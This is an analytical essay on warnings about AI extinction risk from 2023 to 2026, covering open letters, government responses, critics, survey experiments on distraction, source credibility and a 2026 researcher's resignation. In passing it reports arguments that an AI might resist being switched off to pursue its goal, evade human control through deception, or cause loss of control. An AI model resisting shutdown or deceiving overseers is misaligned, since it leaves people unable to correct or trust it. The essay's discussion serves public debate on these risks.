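Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the March open letter calling for a pause. He had helped to popularise backpropagation, the method most neural networks use to learn from their errors, and had worked at Google since it bought his company in 2013. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left. According to Fortune (2023), he told the paper that he partly regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done it. Hinton thought Google had behaved responsibly. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) quotes his correction to the newspaper, which said he had left so that he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks*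 (2023) reports that he wanted researchers to slow down until they understood the risks better, though he did not specify a length of time or a threshold.

The third warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long letter. A short preamble said that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported.

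The format worked as Krueger had hoped. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the first day. Bengio and Russell signed again, and this time so did Hinton, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of Meta's leaders signed. The executives who had not signed the pause letter could sign the new statement because it did not require them to stop, delay or disclose anything.

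A signature on such a short text also reveals little about what the signer believes. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and had second thoughts within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he wrote that people should worry about catastrophic AI risk but would probably see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

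### Press coverage and public opinion

The warnings easily got attention. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) opened with the words "We could all die", and newspapers around the world covered the Center for AI Safety's statement. The effect on public opinion is less clear. The center's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future, but the pollsters had finished before the statement existed. Their result might reflect the pause letter, ChatGPT or decades of films.

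Two years later, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and cannot easily connect extinction to their own lives. Public concern rose more when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships or mental health. Voters therefore put little pressure on governments to prevent extinction in particular, and any effect the statements had in 2023 came mainly from reaching officials.

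### What governments endorsed

Officials had begun listening before 30 May. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May to discuss safe AI development. After the three men signed the statement six days later, Sunak reposted it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

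The White House was vaguer. Asked about the statement, the press secretary replied that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities, an answer that would fit almost any danger from AI. Yet Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared, that a White House strategy document had already mentioned extinction risk that spring.

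Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" in her annual address to the European Parliament in September, when she proposed a global panel on AI (ANSA, 2023). The panel would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, owes less to the statement, since the Commission had proposed it in 2021.

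### The summit, the institutes and the executive order

The best evidence that the warnings led to action comes from Britain. In March 2023 its government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which Hayward called "keenly light touch". On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, it announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety, citing AI's potential existential danger.

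Sunak was still using the statement in October, in a speech at the Royal Society a few days before the summit. In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he quoted it word for word after describing how humanity might lose control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He announced an institute to test new models for the same range of dangers. Larson reports in *Sunak says AI safety must be 'global priority'* that Sunak also reassured his audience that this was not something to lose sleep over.

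Two facts weaken the case for crediting the statement. *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) dates the launch of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce to March 2023, so Britain had created the taskforce, which later became the safety institute, and found its £100 million budget before the statement appeared. The laboratory heads had also spoken to Sunak in private, and nobody can separate the effect of that meeting from the effect of their signatures. The statement probably did more to shape how Sunak justified the programme, and what he asked other governments to discuss, than to start it. The pause letter is also linked to the programme through Ian Hogarth, an investor who signed the letter and later chaired the taskforce.

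The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The participating governments, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration to identify shared AI safety risks and develop policies in response, but nobody there committed to limiting the training of any model. The governments also commissioned an international scientific report, which Bengio later led. The United States announced its own safety institute at the summit.

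On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above any model then known, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order's list of dangerous abilities included a model evading human control through deception.

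These provisions resemble the pause letter's requests to track powerful systems and computing power, and the order's instructions on labelling AI-made material resemble the letter's request for watermarks. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the letter influenced the order, because policy researchers had proposed such measures for years and the White House had been negotiating voluntary safety commitments with the companies since the summer. Unlike Sunak and von der Leyen, who had cited the statement, Biden's officials did not cite either the statement or the letter as their reason. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights at length, which neither document had asked for.

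By the end of 2023, the warnings had won attention and endorsement and had contributed to some action, but they had not produced a lasting rule. A summit declaration is not legally binding, and a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order.

### The case against the statements

The journal Nature (2023) published the best-known objection in an editorial on 29 June. Its editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that drew attention away from harm already occurring. Autocratic states were using AI facial recognition to track people, and biased systems could deny someone welfare, asylum or medical care. The editors thought debates on these subjects were "being starved of oxygen".

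The editors argued that the alarm might do damage as well as waste time. They said the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They said it also lets a narrow group of executives and engineers decide who counts as an expert. The editors wanted companies to submit full test data to independent regulators, as drug makers do, and wanted the British summit to include people who study AI's harms and communities at risk from them.

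The first reason has a precedent in Washington's response to Szilard in 1939. A government can accept that AI may be dangerous and conclude that it must develop it before its rivals do. But the editorial did not assess whether AI might cause extinction. If the danger is real, the editors' argument is about how to discuss it, and they had no grounds for contrasting it with "actual risks".

The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, made this criticism in detail in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a rough standard for the highest risk of extinction that anyone might accept, he used the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. In a widely cited survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent had put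 the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, once AI reached human level, at 5 per cent. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would be five hundred times Price's limit.

The 5 per cent figure is based on opinions, and Price accepted that such probabilities are imprecise and contested. But he argued that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to rely on either. His principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger. It does not establish how much money should go to this danger compared with others, or which measures would reduce it.

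Price's reply is less effective against an argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, because they did not deny that AI might wipe out humanity. They asked whether preventing this was a *global priority*, a term they reserved for problems that are important and urgent. If the signatories thought that existing systems or the next ones might kill everyone, then the executives among them should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments. If they thought the danger was further off, then harms already under way should come first. Lazar and colleagues also thought that people would misuse AI to cause any given disaster well before an AI system could cause it unaided, and that regulation aimed at rogue machines might make this risk worse by giving more power to the few companies that already controlled the technology.

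The choice Lazar and colleagues offered the signatories leaves out the common view that a danger may be ten years away but preparing for it is urgent because preparation will take that long. Governments reason this way about climate change. Lazar and colleagues partly allowed for this view, since they supported precautions against risks that had not yet appeared. They also assumed that dangerous systems would need a major, unforeseeable scientific advance, and the speed of progress since 2023 has weakened that assumption. Their challenge to the executives has held up better. The heads of three laboratories had declared that their product might cause extinction and had kept building it, and the statement did not require them to explain why.

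Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the danger itself. He argued that people fear machines will seek power because humans do, but that intelligence does not by itself create that desire. In his view, humans acquired the drive to dominate and survive through evolution, while a machine has only the goals its designers give it. He also thought that nobody yet had a workable design for human-level AI, so planning its safety was like planning the safety of jet airliners before anyone had invented the jet engine. He believed engineers would make AI safe by improving it step by step, as they had with jets.

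Russell had long since answered the first point. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with a goal as simple as fetching coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off if it understands that it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. The two sides still disagree on the technical question of whether designers can avoid this. The comparison with jets assumes that engineers can learn from accidents, which Joy had questioned in 2000.

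Other critics dismissed the warnings outright. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists past predictions of catastrophe, such as the population bomb and peak oil, and says that the question is not whether those warning about AI are right, "since they are not". Several critics treated the alarm as marketing, and an essay in Scientific American accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscience to misdirect regulators.

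### Did talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

*Nature*'s complaint about distraction can be tested, at least in part. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and these draw effort away from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. As a simpler alternative to the first, the paper suggests that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the alarm.

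Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the alarm distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

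Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If alarm about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read about catastrophe should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the two groups. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

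| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
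| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 before adjustment, 0.67 after |

The headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about it. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harm, and in February they slightly increased it. The only result that favours the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group of the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

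The experiments measured people's answers just after they had read a few headlines, so they cannot show what years of coverage might do. They also don't test *Nature*'s main worry, which was about governments and regulators. Ministers have limited time and research councils have limited money, so both can neglect bias in welfare systems even if every voter still cares about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open how distraction affects institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

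The British summit in 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, as the critics had feared. But the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act two weeks after the extinction statement, with a ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, and Biden's order dealt with discrimination as well as runaway models. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present problems could itself help to prevent extinction. For instance, an independent auditor with access to a company's models could test them for both bias and deception. Present problems and extinction risk do compete for money and time, but lawmakers addressed both in 2023.

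### Reversal and return

The American part of this progress ended after fifteen months, when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The following month, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley. The hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* describes policymakers moving away from existential risk at that meeting and supports the change on the grounds that more urgent problems needed their limited resources. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the Americans later took "safety" out of their institute's name as well. Both institutes kept testing models after governments dropped the safety language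 that had helped to justify them.

Campaigners responded with a much stronger request in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". No government has adopted it, though more than 134,000 people have signed the statement, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio were among the first to sign, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed with them in 2023, were not.

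American policy nevertheless turned back towards oversight in 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The signatories of the pause letter had wanted governments to be able to halt the training of new systems, whereas the department halted the use of finished ones under a legal power that Congress had created for other purposes.

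On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Among them was Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explained that the administration had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord's name is no evidence that officials had come to fear superintelligence. At the launch, the vice-president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

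The companies agreed their first deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

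The accord's use of outside auditors matches one of the pause letter's requests, but little else connects it to the warnings of 2023. Three and a half years of more capable models, and the incidents of 2026, probably mattered more. The accord also falls well short of what the signatories wanted. They had asked for training to stop while protocols shared by all laboratories were written, but training continues and each company has its own internal standards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

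## How much depends on who gives the warning and what they stand to gain?

A recipient who cannot check a warning has to judge the warner's expertise (whether they know enough to be right) and trustworthiness (whether they would report it honestly). Insiders often have the expertise but also have reasons to be less than honest. The chief engineer of a battery firm, for example, may know better than anyone whether its cells catch fire, but also has more reason than most people to give a slanted answer.

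### Who persuades people in experiments

Psychologists have isolated the messenger's effect by changing only the name on a message. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had Yale history students read four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most distrusted. Each also had two versions, which gave much the same facts but reached opposite conclusions, and either source could be named on either version. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, and again immediately afterward.

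The table shows the net change, which is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's conclusion minus the percentage in which a student moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | A medical journal | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
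| Atomic submarines | J. Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper | 0.0% |
| Blame for a steel shortage | A government planning bulletin | 22.9% | An anti-union newspaper columnist | −3.8% |
| The future of cinemas | *Fortune* magazine | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The students paid attention to the distrusted sources, remembering about as many facts from them (3.26 on average on a four-question quiz) as from the trusted ones (3.36). But they were less willing to accept a distrusted source's conclusion, and they tended to judge the same article less fair when it was attributed to one.

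The results varied by topic. *Pravda* and the anti-union columnist had obvious political motives and persuaded almost nobody. The gossip columnist had no evident reason to mislead anyone about cinemas and was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. This suggests that a suspect motive reduces persuasion more than a lack of expertise does. However, each figure comes from only 25 to 36 students, and Hovland and Weiss did not design the experiment to separate the two effects.

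The advantage of a trusted name did not last either. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the experiment, reports that after four weeks the less credible sources had changed as many minds as the credible ones. In similar experiments over the next two decades, the gap usually closed because the trusted source's influence faded, not because the distrusted source's grew. If the same is true of warnings about technology, an eminent name is more useful for getting a quick hearing than for sustaining the months of work needed to make a lasting rule.

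People who have a stake in a subject also pay less attention to the messenger. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, told some participants that they would later have to discuss the topic of a message they were about to read. Six arguments changed these participants' opinions more than two did, and the communicator's likability made no difference. The study tested likability rather than expertise, so its result applies only loosely to insider warnings. But an official who will have to defend a decision is more like these participants than someone who shares a post with friends is.

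Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the effect of motive in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read a newspaper interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have helped him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. So an audience may believe someone with a poor reputation who argues against his own interest.

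The members of Berg's committee were experts in the work they wanted to halt, and Cohen and Boyer signed a request to defer some uses of their own invention. A biologist who suspected the committee of exaggerating would have had to explain what its members gained by it.

### Fame and the wrong kind of expertise

In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, Oppenheimer's name produced the largest change in opinion, although the topic was submarines and he had built bombs. Other warnings have relied on someone's fame in a related field. Einstein's signature helped Szilard's letter reach Roosevelt, although Einstein had done no work on fission. Joy's reputation in computing drew readers to an essay largely about nanotechnology and genetics.

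Einstein's and Joy's fame had different effects once specialists became involved. Fermi and Szilard, who had done the experiments, supported Einstein's letter. Joy had cited specialists too, but the chemist Richard Smalley argued that one of the dangers Joy described was chemically impossible, and Joy could not answer as a chemist. Fame earned outside a field seems to help a warner get attention, but the warning needs support from specialists in the field to survive their scrutiny. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, though.

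AI researchers have a different problem, because they are experts on AI but are also making claims about its effect on the world. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assume the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball has a point, because estimating the chance of extinction also requires a view of how governments, armies and rival companies would respond, which people don't learn by training models. But people who train language models know how fast they are improving and how often they fail to follow instructions. That knowledge is an important part of the estimate, and researchers inside the laboratories see models months before anyone else.

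### When the experts disagree

Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, but LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks the danger is largely imaginary. An outsider who relies on prizes to identify experts therefore cannot tell from this award whom to believe. Counting two against one would not help much, since three people are a tiny sample of the field.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause would be humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be likelier than all the ways together. The wording of the question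 must therefore partly explain these numbers.

In a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers, and the median estimate was again about 5 per cent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, though most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A researcher who gives either 1 or 10 per cent is therefore well within the range of opinion in the field. Both surveys predate the models of 2026, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

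Open disagreement among experts makes a warning easier to refuse because officials can choose the expert whose advice is convenient. In 1945 the officials who had decided to use the bomb could cite Oppenheimer's panel against Franck's. But at Asilomar, biologists who disputed whether recombinant DNA was dangerous at all still agreed to match precautions to estimated risk. They had to agree only on what each type of experiment required. The executives, professors and campaigners who debate extinction from AI have mostly argued about whether the danger is real, and one prominent dissenter is enough to show that experts are split on that question.

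### When the warning sells the product

Insiders who warn about AI seem to be arguing against their own interest, like the criminal who wanted stronger courts. Some critics think the warnings serve that interest. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies worth so much money need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he jokes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it, and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

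The companies had shares to sell in 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own offering at more than $1 trillion.

404 Media also describes critics who believe that AI companies use fear to shape regulation in favour of the companies already in the lead. One is David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, though 404 Media's writer thought the argument would be more compelling from someone other than Sacks and Elon Musk. Ball makes the broadest charge, that the industry has for years promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that both its boasts and its predictions of doom draw on this myth.

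The theory that these warnings are sales pitches is hard to test, because a company that sincerely feared its product and one that only wanted to seem important might issue the same press release. But their staff should say different things in private. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, which is the opposite of what an advertiser would do. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* offers some support, reporting that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned" in conversations with its reporters over several months.

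This is decent evidence that many of the insiders are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Axios itself described the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This may mean that concern grows with knowledge, but senior employees also usually own more shares, so we would expect the same pattern if the warnings were a sales pitch.

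The theory fits chief executives best, employees less well, and people who have resigned least. It also doesn't account for the chance that a warning meant as advertising will backfire. After Coxon's posts, Sacks wrote that Anthropic should have to pause its share offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

### How an honest expert can lose the audience

People may have good reason to ignore a warning even when the person giving it has no product to sell, knows the truth and cares only about the public good. In *Cassandra's Curse* (2021), the economist Philippe Colo shows this with a mathematical model he built to explain why scientists' warnings about climate change have produced so little support for costly measures.

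The model has three main assumptions:

- Each of N contributors gains from their own emissions, while the harm from everyone's emissions falls on all of them.
- An expert learns how severe the harm is and can announce it at no cost, but nobody else can check the announcement.
- The expert wants the best outcome for all contributors together, and they know this.

If contributor *i* emits an amount *eᵢ*, that contributor's payoff is

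*eᵢ* − (*ω*/*β*)(*e₁*^*β* + … + *e_N*^*β*)

The severity of the harm is *ω*, and the contributors know only that it is equally likely to be any value between *a* and *b*. *β*, which is greater than 1, controls how steeply harm rises with emissions. Selfish contributors who believe the severity is *ω* each emit (1/*ω*)^(1/(*β*−1)), while the amount that would be best for the whole group is (1/(*Nω*))^(1/(*β*−1)). Since the second formula has *Nω* in place of *ω*, the expert would need selfish contributors to believe that the harm is *N* times as severe as it really is to get them to emit the right amount.

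Suppose, for example, that two factories share a lake, *β* is 2, and the true severity is 2. A factory that knows this will emit 1/2, but the best amount for both together is 1/4, which a factory would choose only if it thought the severity was 4. An expert who cares about both factories therefore has a reason to say 4. The owners can work this out, so when they hear 4 they suspect the truth is 2, even if it really is 4.

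Saying only "mild" or "severe" instead of giving a number would not help if even "severe" leaves emissions higher than the expert wants. The owners can learn something from the word only if there is some borderline severity at which the expert would be equally content with either one. Here there is no such point, because the expert would say "severe" in every case, so the owners would learn nothing from hearing it.

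Colo proves that an expert's announcement cannot change anyone's beliefs once the number of contributors, *N*, is at least ½(1 + *b*/*a*), where *b*/*a* is the severity of the worst case relative to the mildest. If the worst case is nine times as severe, five contributors are enough. When harm rises less steeply, with *β* at 2 or below, two are enough. The contributors then act on their prior beliefs. Colo calls this a second tragedy of the commons because they emit too much and also lack information that would have helped them. An expert willing to accept the selfish level of emissions would have no reason to exaggerate, so the contributors could believe everything that expert said.

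AI companies resemble the contributors in some ways. Each gains from training a more powerful model, and a catastrophe would harm all of them. But Colo presents his theoretical model as an extreme case and accepts that other mechanisms let some information through in practice. His expert speaks once and has no reputation to protect, whereas a scientist who expects to give advice again next year risks their reputation by exaggerating now.

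Berg's warning escaped the trap in two other ways. Biologists could assess much of the reasoning for themselves, so they did not have to rely on his word alone. He was also one of the contributors and was asking for a halt that would restrict his own research. This was a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone insincere would lose too much by doing it. In Colo's model the expert gives up nothing by speaking, so has no way to send such a signal.

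### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 when he resigned. He had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, rather than on safety. On 8 September 2026 he published seven posts on X, writing that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that no other human activity was as dangerous.

Coxon criticised his two employers for different failings. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, had not fully absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was real but inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide alone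 whether to build such systems. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

Coxon made his requests in later posts in the thread, which paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*. He suggested that safety might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" and wrote that nobody should start the last stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack". He asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions. He said he was leaving the industry.

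Coxon left Anthropic after about four months. Employees there have to stay for six months before they own any of the shares in their pay, so he received none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Anthropic employees quickly and publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that developers had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly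 accurate.

Support also came from outside Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, also wanted the industry to slow down. Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at the US government's AI standards centre, wrote that a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control could happen very soon. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of extinction seemed "not unreasonable". On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. By then, according to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views.

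Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warning at a defence industry conference two days after the posts appeared. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and described Coxon's message as every existing fear gathered into one well-written tweet. He added that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit any harm. His response was closer to dismissal than to a reasoned rebuttal, because he did not explain why these remedies would be enough. He was also not neutral, since the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over restrictions on the military use of its models and was moving its classified work to other suppliers. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had no such dispute and gave a more substantial reason for doubt. He considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no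 realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Two days after the posts, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune were already working on the bill. The posts may have made the senators hurry, but they did not unite them, although The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited them with doing so. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had also called for a pause before Coxon did.

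The senators' bill was also much narrower than what Coxon wanted. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

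Advocacy groups tried to use the moment to push for stronger rules. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published their letter on 16 September. It cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and the summer's incidents, and asked the Senate to require independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. Thirteen days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the parties still had no agreement, so no committee could take up the bill before the November election. Three weeks after the posts, Coxon had drawn enormous attention and some endorsement from senators, but no new law had passed.

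### Did the lost shares make people listen?

Other insiders had resigned with similar warnings and reached far fewer people than Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026) compares their audiences in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that the world was in peril drew about a million. By paddo's count, Coxon's audience was 28 times Leike's.

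Expertise cannot explain the difference. Leike had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent systems, and Sharma had also worked on safety, but Coxon had not. Lichtenberg points out that more senior and better-qualified people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023.

The shares look like a better explanation, but the timing makes it doubtful. Coxon gave up his shares, which the others may not have done. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested. But Coxon revealed the sacrifice in an interview the day after he resigned, and when Axios published it, his post already had more than 115 million views. Few of those readers could have known about the shares. They did know that he had given up his job, but so had Leike and Sharma.

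The sacrifice probably mattered more to people deciding whether to believe him. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon's post but admired him for giving up his Anthropic shares, which she thought protected him from the charge of preaching restraint while making millions from the share offering. His OpenAI shares slightly weaken this protection, because a suspicious reader could say that trouble for Anthropic might help its main rival. But those shares would lose value if governments took his advice, so he was still arguing against his own interest.

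There is a more serious limit in Colo's model, where contributors are sure the expert means well but doubt the announcement because someone who means well has a reason to exaggerate. Giving up shares shows that Coxon was not trying to raise Anthropic's price, which answers Serazio, but it does not show that his estimate of the danger was accurate. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might think that high enough to resign over and also think it worth exaggerating the danger.

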